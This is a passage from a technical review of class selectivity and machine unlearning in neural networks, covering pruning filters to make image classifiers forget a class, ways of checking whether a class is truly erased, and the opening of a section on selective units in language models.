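The experiments show that convolutional image classifiers can reach ordinary accuracy with much lower mean class selectivity in their hidden layers, but not that they can do without selective units entirely. If a layer of 512 units had 20 with an index of 0.9 and 492 with an index of 0.09, its mean would be about 0.12, the same mean at which ResNet18 performed about as well as after ordinary training. Earlier ablations showed that 20 units can account for most of a network's ability to recognise a class, so a few selective units could be important without raising the mean much. This objection is weaker for ResNet20 and VGG16, which lost only one or two per cent of their accuracy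 at means of about 0.01 and 0.03.

The results also do not rule out a need for other kinds of selectivity. A unit that responds to edges, for example, can have a low class selectivity index, in which case the regularizer barely penalizes it. Leavitt and Morcos confirmed that the regularizer also lowered precision and mutual information, two other measures of how much information a unit carries about class, so the finding does not depend on one index. But all three measures concern classes, not edges, textures or object parts.

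They also caution that their findings may not hold beyond image classification, or even beyond the standard datasets they used. Ranadive and colleagues extended the work to ImageNet but not to other tasks, and note that selectivity may play a different role in language networks.

Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that training with the regularizer may lead to a different solution from ordinary training. Even if one network learns to recognise goldfinches without a goldfinch unit, another may still rely on one. Training with the regularizer shows which solutions are possible, but anyone who wants to change an existing network still needs to test that network to find out which solution it has learned.

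## Can a network forget a chosen class when its filters are pruned?

Researchers have stopped image classifiers from recognising a chosen class by pruning the filters that respond most to it. Class forgetting is the task of making a trained network lose one class (the forget class) while keeping its accuracy on the others (the retained classes), with far less computation than training a new network. The usual motive is privacy law, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, and a trained network may still contain traces of that data.

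Researchers usually compare the altered network with a retrained reference, a network trained from scratch without the forget class. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024) write in *Federated Unlearning* that, ideally, an attacker who holds the altered network could extract nothing specific to the forgotten data. Most studies check much less. According to *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026), they mainly report accuracy on the forget class and the retained classes, and the time taken.

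A score of 0% on the forget class is necessary for forgetting but is weak evidence of it. A reference network trained without the label "truck" will probably classify most trucks as automobiles. A network that classifies every truck as a frog also scores 0% on trucks, but it doesn't behave like the reference.

### Filters as words, classes as documents

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) introduced the first pruning method for this task in *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning*. They designed it for federated learning, in which many devices, such as phones, train one shared network by sending updates to a central server instead of their pictures. The server has no pictures, so it cannot retrain the network by itself, and some of the devices that took part earlier may no longer be available.

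Wang and colleagues choose filters with TF-IDF, a score that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document. A word scores high if it makes up a large share of the document and appears in few others. They treat each unit (which they call a "channel") as a word and each class as a document.

Each device runs its own pictures through the network and calculates every unit's mean activation for each class, as for the class selectivity index. The server combines these class means from all the devices and calculates, within each layer:

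TF = unit's mean activation for the forget class ÷ sum of all units' mean activations for that class

IDF = log[(1 + number of classes) ÷ (1 + number of classes for which the unit is at least as active as the layer's average unit)]

score = TF × IDF

Suppose a layer has four units, the network has ten classes, and the forget class is trucks. The average activation for trucks is 5.

| Unit | Mean activation for trucks | TF | Classes where it reaches the layer's average | IDF | Score |
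|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.4 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| B | 6 | 0.3 | 1 (trucks) | 1.70 | 0.51 |
| C | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| D | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.30 | 0.13 |

Unit A is the most active for trucks but ranks last, because it is active for almost everything. Unit B ranks first because it is fairly active for trucks and for nothing else.

The server then prunes the highest-scoring units in several layers at once. Wang and colleagues pruned 5% of units in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and up to 15% in VGG networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Finally, the devices fine-tune the pruned network by continuing ordinary training on pictures of only the retained classes.

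### The pruned networks had collapsed

Wang and colleagues removed the last class of each dataset from eight networks. Accuracy on that class was 0% in every network after pruning and remained 0% after fine-tuning. Accuracy on the retained classes differed greatly between the two stages, as these five cases show.

| Network and dataset | Forget class, original | Retained, original | Retained, after pruning | Retained, after fine-tuning | Retained, retrained reference |
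|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 83.3% | 20.8% | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 84.0% | 11.1% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 83.5% | 11.1% | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 54.0% | 50.0% | 5.4% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 52.0% | 52.2% | 1.0% | 58.8% | 59.0% |

After pruning, ResNet56 and VGG19 scored exactly 11.11% on the nine retained CIFAR-10 classes, the same as a network that gives one answer, say "frog", to every picture (1 ÷ 9). On the 99 retained CIFAR-100 classes, VGG19 scored 1.02%, and giving one answer to every picture would score 1.01% (1 ÷ 99). These networks had probably stopped classifying altogether. A network that always answers with the same retained class also scores 0% on the forget class, so their 0% scores there are not evidence that pruning picked out the right filters.

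Another of their experiments shows the same lack of precision. They removed airplanes and dogs from ResNet20 one after the other. The original network recognised 81.9% of the pictures in these two classes. After they pruned for only the first class, it recognised 0.25% of them, so accuracy on the class they had not yet targeted was at most 0.5%.

Wang and colleagues take the fast recovery during fine-tuning as a sign that they had cut the right channels. Their pruned networks needed about 8 to 11 times fewer rounds of training than a new network. This shows that the pruned networks kept something useful, but a new network is a weak baseline. A comparison with the original network, fine-tuned on the retained classes without pruning, would be more informative because that network starts at 83% instead of 21%.

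The fine-tuned networks were also more accurate than the originals, by about seven points on CIFAR-100. Dropping one class in a hundred makes the task only slightly easier, so the original networks had probably not finished training.

### Scaling filters down instead of deleting them

Gong, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning*, avoided this collapse. Their method has two parts, and the first has to happen while the network is being trained, before anyone asks it to forget a class. They write each filter's weights as a row of a matrix W and add a penalty to the loss:

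loss = cross-entropy + λ × ‖W Wᵀ − I‖

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of W Wᵀ is the dot product of two filters, found by multiplying their matching weights and adding the results. The penalty is zero if every filter has length 1 and is at right angles (orthogonal) to every other. Two identical filters of length 1 have a dot product of 1 instead of 0, which increases the penalty, so training discourages exact copies.

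The penalty applies to weights, though, not activations, so two orthogonal filters can still respond to the same pictures, for example if one detects a truck's wheels and the other its windscreen. A layer also can't always satisfy the penalty. If it has 64 filters with 27 weights each, at most 27 of them can be orthogonal to one another.

The second part begins when someone wants to remove a class. For each filter, Gong and colleagues take the highest activation anywhere in its feature map and average it over pictures:

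D = average for the forget class − average for the retained classes

The method then selects the filters with the highest D in each layer. With a pruning ratio of 5%, that means 4 filters in a layer of 64 and 26 in a layer of 512. Unlike the class selectivity index, which is a ratio, D is a difference, so it favours strongly active filters. A filter that averages 8 for trucks and 2 for the other classes has a D of 6, while one that averages 1 for trucks and 0 for the others has a D of only 1, although its response is more specific to trucks.

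Gong and colleagues multiply the weights of the selected filters by 1 − S instead of deleting them, where

S = the larger of λ and 1 − k ÷ N

N is the number of selected filters, and k is the filter's place in the ranking. This λ is separate from the one in the loss. With four filters and λ = 0.4, the values of S are 0.75, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, so the filters keep 25%, 50%, 60% and 60% of their weights. The aim is to avoid an abrupt disturbance and leave filters that fine-tuning can still adjust.

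Gentler pruning preserved much more accuracy on the retained classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, deleting the chosen filters completely (λ = 1) left 66.47% accuracy on those classes. Pruning the same filters with λ = 0.4 left 90.34%, with 0% accuracy on the forget class. Lowering λ to 0.2 raised retained accuracy to 91.67%, but the network still classified 5.3% of the forget-class images correctly.

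They also compared orthogonal training with ordinary training, again without fine-tuning.

| Filters scaled down | Orthogonal: forget class | Orthogonal: retained | Ordinary: forget class | Ordinary: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.7% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 92.3% |
| 2% | 42.0% | 92.8% | 84.4% | 92.3% |
| 3% | 16.1% | 91.9% | 76.4% | 92.2% |
| 4% | 1.7% | 90.4% | 68.3% | 92.0% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 90.3% | 43.3% | 89.6% |

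In both networks, the forget class lost far more accuracy than the retained classes. Scaling down 2% of the filters in the orthogonal network brought accuracy on the forget class to the same level as scaling down 5% in the ordinary network. This would be expected if ordinary training leaves more spare copies of the same information. But the comparison covers one design and one dataset, and it lacks a control that scales down the same number of random filters.

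The pruned ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 networks scored 0% on the forget class across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Their accuracy on the retained classes was one to seven points below the retrained reference. Pruning took less than a second, whereas retraining took from about an hour to more than six hours. Those times exclude the orthogonal training, which makes the original network take longer to train and can't be used on a network already trained in the ordinary way.

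Fine-tuning ResNet-18 for three to five epochs took another 15 to 19 seconds. For the first CIFAR-10 class, it raised retained accuracy from 90.34% to 92.47%, slightly above the reference's 92.29% but still below the original network's 94.13%.

Fine-tuning may also undo some of the pruning. Residual networks use batch normalization, which during training rescales each filter's output to a standard spread. A filter whose weights have shrunk to a quarter of their size then passes on almost the same signal as before. In testing, batch normalization uses stored averages instead, so shrinking the weights does weaken the signal before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the forget class remained at zero after fine-tuning, but this doesn't prove that the filters stayed suppressed.

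### Forgetting a class while making the network smaller

Engineers who prune a network for size usually remove the filters that matter least to any class. Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, combine this with forgetting. They work with groups of connected weights that have to be removed together, and calculate a sensitivity score for each group:

sensitivity = size of the gradient on the forget class ÷ size of the gradient on the retained classes

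The gradient on the forget class measures how strongly the group's weights affect a loss that is lowest when the network gives all classes equal probability. The gradient on the retained classes uses the ordinary loss. A high score therefore means that the group's weights affect the network's answers on the forget class more than they affect its accuracy on the retained classes.

Tai and colleagues divide each group's sensitivity by the median and add 1. They then divide the group's ordinary importance, which depends on the size of its weights, by the result. A group with an importance of 10 and three times the median sensitivity scores 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, while one with an importance of 5 and a quarter of the median sensitivity scores 5 ÷ 1.25 = 4. The method therefore prunes the first group before the second, even though the first has larger weights.

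Tai and colleagues first train the network with a penalty that shrinks sensitive groups, and also raise its loss on the forget class. They then prune the groups with the lowest adjusted importance. Finally, they fine-tune the network, again raising the loss on the forget class while lowering it on the retained classes.

Removing half the channels in every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reduced it from 11.17 million weights to 2.80 million. The reference was a network retrained without the class to be forgotten and then pruned by the same amount. The results for forgetting one class are averages over all ten classes.

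| Procedure | Retained test accuracy, one class removed | Retained test accuracy, five classes removed | Time for one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain, then prune | 94.27% | 96.38% | 2,241 s |
| Prune with no forgetting objective | 94.72% | 96.60% | 989 s |
| PruneForget | 93.86% | 96.17% | 984 s |

All three procedures gave 0% accuracy on the forget class. The plain pruning in the second row must have used only images of the retained classes for training, because training on the full dataset would have kept the forget class. It did about as well as PruneForget without using a score to identify which filters belonged to that class.

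Tai and colleagues emphasise that PruneForget had the smallest average gap from the reference when they removed one class, 0.14 against 0.15 for plain pruning. The average uses absolute differences, so it penalised plain pruning for being more accurate than the reference. They also compared the networks' full output probabilities using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical outputs. Plain pruning was slightly closer to the reference by this measure, at 0.25 against 0.28. Guiding the pruning with the sensitivity score made no measurable difference to forgetting a class in this classifier.

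Other ways of combining pruning with forgetting did worse. Tai and colleagues adapted LLM-Eraser, a method built for language models, to this network, and it lowered test accuracy on the retained classes to 76.69%.

### How much comes from fine-tuning?

The table from PruneForget suggests that training without the forget class can be enough to make a classifier stop predicting it. The cross-entropy loss may explain why. If no training image shows a truck, "truck" is always the wrong answer, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the truck score equals the probability the network assigns to "truck". That probability is always above zero, so every training step pushes the score down. Changing the last layer is enough to lower the score, so accuracy on trucks can reach zero while earlier filters still respond to them. Other tests are needed to find out whether the information is gone.

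Training without certain data doesn't always make a network forget it quickly. Romandini and colleagues found that a shared model forgot one device's data very slowly after the device stopped taking part in training. But other devices can still supply pictures of the same classes in that case, so the model isn't trained to stop predicting any of them.

An image generator gives a clearer exception. Tai and colleagues pruned DiT-XL/2, which generates pictures of a requested ImageNet class. After plain pruning, a separate classifier still recognised the class to be forgotten in 95.64% of the new pictures, averaged over five classes. After PruneForget, it recognised the class in none of them, and pictures of other classes stayed close in quality to those from plain pruning. Plain pruning may have failed because a generator's classes don't compete for a single answer, so training on other classes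 needn't suppress the missing one. This can't be the whole explanation, because plain pruning did make a smaller generator forget, though that model was fine-tuned for 100,000 steps, compared with 30,000 for DiT-XL/2.

Tai and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, but only on a harder task, forgetting a random half of the training pictures. Every class remains in this task, so the network can't succeed just by no longer predicting one of them. The average gap from the reference fell from 0.78 with plain pruning to 0.41 with the first stage added, to 0.34 with the second, and to 0.06 with all three. Giving every group the same sensitivity raised the gap from 0.06 to 0.73. So the score helped with forgetting randomly chosen pictures, where plain pruning fell short, but it could add almost nothing for a whole class.

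Among these three studies, the results of Gong and colleagues before fine-tuning are therefore the best evidence that pruning filters by selectivity can by itself make a network forget a class. *ModHiFi* (Kashyap, Murti and colleagues, 2025) also reports complete forgetting for every CIFAR-10 class without fine-tuning, but it chooses filters differently.

### Why selectivity can work for one class

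The earlier ablations showed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it lowers average accuracy. For class forgetting, a small effect on average accuracy is an advantage. The ideal filter to remove is one whose loss ruins accuracy on trucks and leaves the other classes unaffected. Zhou and colleagues found that more selective units tend to come closer to this pattern, which makes them suitable targets even though they looked unimportant in tests of average accuracy.

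Removing filters in groups also helps because it can remove redundant copies together. Ablating one filter at a time can miss these copies, but they respond to the same pictures, so they have similar selectivity scores and the top 5% is likely to include them all. Scores for single filters also contain errors, and removing a group can work even if some of its filters are irrelevant.

The pruning scores, TF-IDF and D, also depend on how strongly a filter responds to the forget class, not just how selectively. Hayne and colleagues found that removing units that responded both strongly and selectively usually did the most damage to a class. But neither score accounts for a filter's outgoing weights, so both can still select filters that later layers hardly use.

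### Choosing filters by their measured effect

The alternative is to ablate filters and measure what happens to the class, as Zhou and colleagues did in their greedy search. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, developed a version that can handle large networks. They took a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters and set a random 5% of them to zero, repeating this 100,000 times with different filters. After each ablation, they recorded the margin on each test picture, that is, the correct class's lead over its closest rival. They then fitted a linear regression for each picture:

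margin ≈ constant + sum of the coefficients of the filters still in place

A filter's coefficient estimates how much the margin would fall if the filter were removed. The margin can fall without changing the network's answer, so redundant filters should get substantial coefficients too. Shah and colleagues used these coefficients to choose filters whose removal made a network forget specific classes, with no further training.

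This approach measures the filters' actual influence, but it took Shah and colleagues 100,000 ablations, whereas Gong and colleagues needed only one pass through the network with one to five pictures. The regression also assumes that the effects of filters add up. Its predictions closely matched the measured effects when a new random 5% of filters was removed, but they may be less accurate when every filter that matters to one class is removed, because that is a far more one-sided change.

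Kashyap and colleagues take a middle course. They measure how well each channel's contribution to the next layer can reproduce that layer's output, after the best possible rescaling:

fidelity = 1 − (average squared error of the reproduction ÷ average squared size of the output)

The contribution combines the channel's activation with its outgoing weights, so this score includes information that TF-IDF and D leave out. It requires no labels or gradients, and it works with synthetic images, so it can be used when the original training data are unavailable. However, it measures only the effect on the next layer. Kashyap and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a small error there causes at most a proportionally small error in the final output, but a large error there doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the answer.

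None of these studies compares choosing filters by selectivity with choosing them by measured effect to make the same network forget the same class. The closest evidence comes from Melander and colleagues, who destroyed recognition of a class with fewer removals when they grouped feature maps by contribution instead of activation. Selectivity takes less compute to measure, but using it may require removing larger groups.

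### Harm to similar classes

Filters rarely serve only one class. Wang and colleagues show a channel in VGG16 that responds to written text and helps the network recognise both airliners and digital watches. Pruning that channel to make the network forget airliners could therefore also harm its recognition of digital watches, even though the two classes don't look alike. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) describes a general risk that existing methods may erase features shared by several classes.

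The scores do little to stop either method from pruning a filter that matters as much to automobiles as to trucks, the class to be forgotten. In a ten-class network, a filter that reaches the layer's average only for trucks has an IDF of 1.70. If it also reaches the average for automobiles, the IDF is 1.30, a reduction of less than a quarter. With 100 classes, the reduction is only about 10%. The score D has the same weakness. A filter that averages 8 for trucks and 0 for everything else has a D of 8. If it also averages 8 for automobiles, its average over the nine retained classes is 0.89, and D is still 7.11.

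Average accuracy can hide a large loss in a single class. When Gong and colleagues removed the first CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18, average accuracy on the nine retained classes fell by 3.79 points before fine-tuning. If the whole loss had been in one similar class, that class's accuracy would have fallen by 34 points. In VGG-16, the largest average fall was about ten points, enough to bring one class's accuracy close to zero if the loss were all in that class.

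Fine-tuning can repair this kind of harm because the similar class is still in the training data. After fine-tuning, no class differed from the retrained reference by more than 0.59 points in the three networks for which Wang and colleagues report the comparison.

Removing the truck class can raise accuracy on a similar class, such as automobiles, because the network no longer mistakes automobiles for trucks. This gain can offset the harm from pruning filters that both classes use, so an unchanged automobile score would not prove that pruning had left the automobile features intact.

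## Does pruning erase the class or only stop the network from naming it?

Deleting the row of output-layer weights that produces a class's score reduces a classifier's accuracy on that class to 0%. In a ResNet-18, the truck row holds 512 of about 11 million weights. Without it the network can't predict "truck", but every filter still responds to trucks as before, and putting the row back restores the class. An accuracy of 0% is therefore not enough to show that a method has erased a class.

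Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, used this deletion as a control and called it "hiding". They removed one CIFAR-10 class from a small convolutional network. Hiding gave 0% accuracy on that class, 100% accuracy on the retained training pictures, and 21.0% error on the whole test set. The retrained reference had the same two accuracies and 21.1% test error. One of their own methods, which destroys information by adding noise mainly to weights that matter little to the retained classes, looked worse than hiding, with 97.4% accuracy on the retained training pictures and 23.7% test error.

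More elaborate methods can have much the same effect as changing only the output layer. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) applied several forgetting methods both to whole networks and to the output layer alone. One method gives random labels to pictures of the class to be forgotten and continues training. For one CIFAR-10 class, it reduced accuracy on that class to 0% either way, and accuracy on the retained classes was slightly higher when only the output layer changed (93.4% against 92.9%).

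Gao and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the last hidden layer. In a well-trained classifier, the activations for pictures of one class cluster around their mean, and the row of output weights for that class points in nearly the same direction as the mean. If the mean for trucks is (3, 1) and the truck row is also (3, 1), an average truck gets a truck score of 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. Reversing the row to (−3, −1) changes the score to −10 without changing the activations. After forgetting, the rows for the retained classes still matched their means, but the row for the forget class did not. The activations for pictures of the forget class often still formed a cluster.

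*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves that a network whose outputs are identical to the reference's may still not have erased the class. Suppose the last hidden layer has a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Its activation could be 5 for every truck and 0 for everything else without affecting any class score. Evidence of erasure therefore has to come from inside the network, or from what happens when someone trains it further.

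### Why the comparison is with a retrained network

A network can hold some information about a class without having seen any pictures of it. For example, Golatkar and colleagues note that one could still guess that a forgotten person has two eyes from a network trained on other people's faces. They define forgetting by the additional information that comes from the forgotten pictures. Under this definition, any measurement of the altered networks, such as accuracy or relearning time, should have the same distribution as it does for networks that were never trained on those pictures.

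They also trained two copies of a digit classifier from the same random seed, one of them on data with no 5s. Some filters specialised in 5s and differed between the copies, while others stayed the same, so only some filters depended on having 5s in the training set.

The same reasoning applies to a network trained without cat images. It may have learned filters for fur, ears and whiskers from dogs and other animals, and those filters could separate cats from other classes quite well. The figures below are invented to show how this affects a linear probe test.

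| Network (invented figures) | Its own accuracy on cats | Linear probe's accuracy on cats |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 94% |
| Retrained without cats | 0% | 75% |
| Altered network A | 0% | 93% |
| Altered network B | 0% | 76% |
| Altered network C | 0% | 20% |

A and B both fail if the standard is zero accuracy. But A is 18 points more accurate than the reference, which suggests that it retains information from the cat pictures, while B roughly matches the reference. C has lost features that a network would normally learn from other animals, so it would be worth checking its accuracy on dogs.

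A single retrained network is an unreliable standard, because another random seed would give different features. Yong and colleagues therefore trained ten, using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. They compared the networks' last hidden layers using centred kernel alignment, which gives identical layers a score of 1. On pictures of the forget class, pairs of retrained networks typically scored between 0.78 and 0.84. An eleventh, held out as a check, scored 0.80. The original network scored 0.58 against the retrained ones, and the networks produced by the seven forgetting methods scored from 0.02 to 0.63, all below this range.

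This comparison detects any difference from the reference, including general damage to the network. The method that scored 0.02 had also cut accuracy on the retained classes to 28%, so its low score isn't evidence that it preserved the forget class.

### What linear probes recover

Researchers test an altered network by training a linear probe on its last hidden layer, using labelled pictures of every class, including the forgotten one. The probe can detect any class information recoverable from a weighted sum of that layer's activations. If only the class's output row had been deleted, the probe would show that the information was still there by learning that row again.

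Gao and colleagues probed networks after using several methods to remove one class, called the forget class. NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forget class while keeping it low on the others. SCRUB trains the network to match the original network's outputs except on the forget class, where it trains them to differ. The SVD method removes directions in activation space that carry the forget class. The altered networks below had at most 2% accuracy on the forget class, measured from their own outputs.

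| Network | Probe accuracy on forget class, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 60.8% |
| Retrained reference | 77.4% | 85.2% | 46.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 58.0% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 58.0% |
| SVD | 61.8% | 67.0% | 60.4% |

The reference is a network that never trained on the class. On CIFAR-10, the random-labels method left almost all the information about the class in place, while the other three methods reduced the probe's performance to below the reference level. On Tiny ImageNet, performance stayed well above that level after all four methods. The CIFAR-100 results are the strongest argument for using a reference, because the probe recognised the class better in the reference network than in the original.

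That odd result may arise partly because accuracy on the forget class doesn't count pictures from other classes that the probe wrongly assigns to it. In the retrained CIFAR-100 network, accuracy on the 99 retained classes was 76.0% with the network's own output layer and 74.1% with the probe, which means the probe classified about 190 fewer test pictures correctly. The forget class has only 100 test pictures, so if the probe assigned most of those 190 to it, more than half of the probe's "forget class" answers were wrong.

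Gao and colleagues propose fixing each output row to its class's mean activation, so that a network can't lower a class's score just by changing the row's direction. Combined with an existing method, this reduced the probe's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 forget class to 31.2%, far below the reference's 77.4%, while lowering accuracy on the retained classes by about two points. The network itself still classified 12.9% of the forget-class images correctly. Gao and colleagues count the low probe score as an improvement on retraining, but by Golatkar and colleagues' definition it is another difference from a network that never had the data. Which standard to use depends on the purpose. Someone deleting personal data wants no trace of those particular pictures, while someone who wants a network to be useless for recognising a class may prefer a probe score below the reference's.

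Other evaluations use different probes. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) trains a probe only to separate forgotten classes from retained ones, and checks separately whether the features have moved towards the retrained reference. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) averages the activations of a few forget-class pictures and tests whether other pictures of the class lie close to that average. It also retrains the output layer on retained classes alone. That training doesn't reward naming the forgotten class, so if the network starts naming it again, the features may still encode it.

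### Membership inference

A membership inference attack predicts whether a particular picture was in the training data. It relies on networks tending to be more confident about pictures they trained on. It suits privacy questions, where the concern is whether someone's data had a detectable effect on the network.

A membership inference attack on a whole class is easy to defeat without erasing anything. If a network gives every truck image almost no probability of being a truck, an attack that reads only that probability can't distinguish training images of trucks from new ones. Gao and colleagues consider membership inference irrelevant to class forgetting, since the question there is whether anyone can retrieve the class.

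The attack's score can also be too low. In Yong and colleagues' experiments, the attack scored 81.1% on the original network and 26.3% on one retrained without the data. Two forgetting methods brought the score below 5%, which would usually be read as forgetting better than a network that had never had the data. Golatkar and colleagues warn that such overcorrection can draw attention to the forgotten pictures. After training with random labels, their network was unusually close to pure guessing on those pictures, so its outputs revealed which ones someone had tried to remove.

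### Relearning time

Golatkar and colleagues also introduced a test in which they trained each altered network on the forgotten pictures and counted the epochs until its loss fell to a fixed level. Networks altered by hiding, random labels or raising the loss on the forget class all relearned quickly, even though their error on that class had risen to between 88% and 100%. Networks treated with added noise took longer, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the pictures.

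Gao and colleagues object that relearning time is an unsuitable measure because performance on a forgotten class is so easy to recover. This is a good objection to treating fast relearning as proof of memory, since a retrained network with good general features may also learn a new class quickly. Comparing relearning times with the reference network's partly answers it.

Yong and colleagues made that comparison with only five pictures of the forget class. They fine-tuned each network until it recognised 90% of the class's test pictures. The methods they tested include SSD, which scales down individual weights that are especially important for the forget class; POUR-D, which was designed to change hidden features; and Amnesiac, which works by further training.

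| Network | Membership inference | Probe accuracy on forget class | Epochs to relearn | Retained accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 26.3% | 45.1% | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) | 36–58% |
| SSD | 4.9% | 70.2% | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 11.0% | 70.2% | 15–16 (2 of 3) | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 40.2% | 46.0% | 4–5 (3 of 3) | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 4.2% | 74.7% | not reached (0 of 3) | – |

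SSD and POUR-D seem to hide the class information, because probes recovered the class well above the reference level and the networks relearned it sooner, with less harm to the other classes. SCRUB's relearning in four or five epochs is much weaker evidence, because its 0% accuracy on the retained classes is consistent with a network that labels every image "airplane", which would get every airplane right and everything else wrong.

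Probing and relearning can give conflicting results, as they did for Amnesiac. A probe could identify the forget class more easily from the Amnesiac network's features than from the SSD network's, yet the Amnesiac network never relearned the class within the time allowed. This may be because a probe starts with a new output layer, while relearning has to undo the forgetting method's changes to the old one. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain, because each was run only three times.

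Probe scores aren't comparable between studies. The retrained reference scored 45% here and 77% in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although both used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The scores probably differ because the networks and probes were trained differently. SCRUB scored close to the reference in both studies.

All these relearning tests use real pictures of the forgotten class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) instead tries to recover the class with synthetic pictures, and uses real ones only for a separate linear probe. It reports results for each forgotten class separately, and some classes were easier to recover than others.

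### What the pruning studies tested

The studies that pruned filters to forget a class judged forgetting mostly by the networks' outputs. Wang and colleagues compared accuracy with the retrained reference and also ran a membership inference attack on four CIFAR-10 networks after pruning and fine-tuning. The attack's success rate was within 0.63 percentage points of its rate on the reference.

Gong and colleagues, who scale filters down instead of deleting them, trained an attack on the confidence scores for the forget class. It scored 0% on the retrained reference in all nine combinations of network and dataset, and between 0.1% and 9.7% on their pruned networks. These figures are probably the share of forget-class pictures that the attack labelled as training data, since even random guessing would be about 50% accurate on a balanced set. The pruned networks' outputs therefore differ slightly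 from the reference's. But an attack that reads only the forget-class score could not distinguish erasing the class from deleting its output row.

Gong and colleagues also ran Wang and colleagues' method and got 0%, the same as the reference. They suggest that its long fine-tuning on retained classes disrupts the original features. That may be so, but fine-tuning also directly lowers the forget class's score, which would also affect the attack's result. Their heatmaps come closer to testing the hidden features. After pruning, the network responded less to a picture of the forget class in the regions that had mattered before. But these are only a few examples, and heatmaps of this kind depend on a class score as well as on the hidden features.

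Neither group ran a linear probe or measured relearning time. Tai and colleagues compared their pruned networks with a reference network that was retrained and then pruned, but they compared accuracy and output probabilities, which also describe only outputs. The pruning results therefore show that these networks stopped naming the class, often in much the same way as the reference, but don't show what remained in the hidden layers.

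### Do deleted filters leave less to recover?

Deleting filters may remove a class more thoroughly than fine-tuning does, because a deleted filter has no weights left to reuse. Fine-tuning can stop the network from predicting a class by changing the output weights for that class, while leaving the earlier filters untouched. After deletion, relearning the class would require rebuilding the lost filter's feature or using a version of it from elsewhere in the network.

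Scaling a filter down is a weaker intervention than removing it. In a plain network without biases, shrinking a filter's weights to a quarter makes its activations a quarter as large but leaves them in the same places. A probe on that layer could compensate with weights four times as large. After Gong and colleagues' soft pruning, much of the information about the class could therefore remain readable at that layer, even if the network's final answer no longer reflected it.

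Deleting filters may leave information about the class in other filters. Hayne and colleagues found that a probe can even use units that respond mainly to other classes. Fine-tuning may then rebuild some of what was lost. A network that still has to recognise automobiles needs features for wheels and windscreens, which would also help it relearn trucks. The retrained reference would have these features too, so they would count against pruning only if they made trucks easier to recover from the pruned network than from the reference.

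The closest evidence comes from two methods that suppress parts of the computation without deleting filters. SSD left the class much easier to read than in the reference model. The SVD method left it harder to read on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but easier on Tiny ImageNet.

None of these experiments compares deleted filters with fine-tuned weights by probing or relearning, so the question remains open. A fair test would make four copies of one trained network forget the same class, each by a different method: deleting selective filters, deleting the same number of random filters, fine-tuning, or deleting only the output row. The reference network, which never trained on the class, would need as many filters as the pruned copies, because a smaller network may be slower to learn a class whether or not it has trained on it before. Probing every layer before and after a further round of fine-tuning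 would show whether the class was gone and whether the extra training brought it back.

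## What happens when selective units are removed from language models?

Removing a group of selective units from a language model can damage a chosen capability more than the rest of the model's performance, but in experiments so far the damage has been less specific than when the target is a single image class in a vision network. The results have also depended on the capability. Pruning units selective for computer code mostly damaged performance on code, but removing the units most selective for mathematics, or for reasoning about other people's beliefs, did not reliably do more harm than removing random units.

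### Units and capabilities in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict one token after another. For each token the model holds a list of numbers, several thousand long in the larger models, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which works on one token at a time:

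output = W_out × σ(W_in × z + b_in) + b_out

Here z is the token's list of numbers and σ is the rectifier or a smoother version of it. Each number that σ produces is the activation of one feed-forward unit. The block adds the outputs of both layers to the token's list. Researchers have also ablated units inside the attention layers and single entries in the list that a block outputs. A transformer unit has one activation for each token, so its selectivity depends on averages over many tokens instead of many pictures.

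An image class has its own score in the output layer and its own labelled test pictures, but a capability such as writing code has neither. The output layer has one row of weights per token, and code shares many of its tokens with prose. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) used Python files for its tests, and the 50 most common tokens in those files include "the", "of" and "License", presumably because programmers write comments and copyright notices in English. Deleting the row for "import" would also stop a model from writing about import duties. Pochinkov and Schoots left the output layer alone partly to avoid blacklisting words in other domains.

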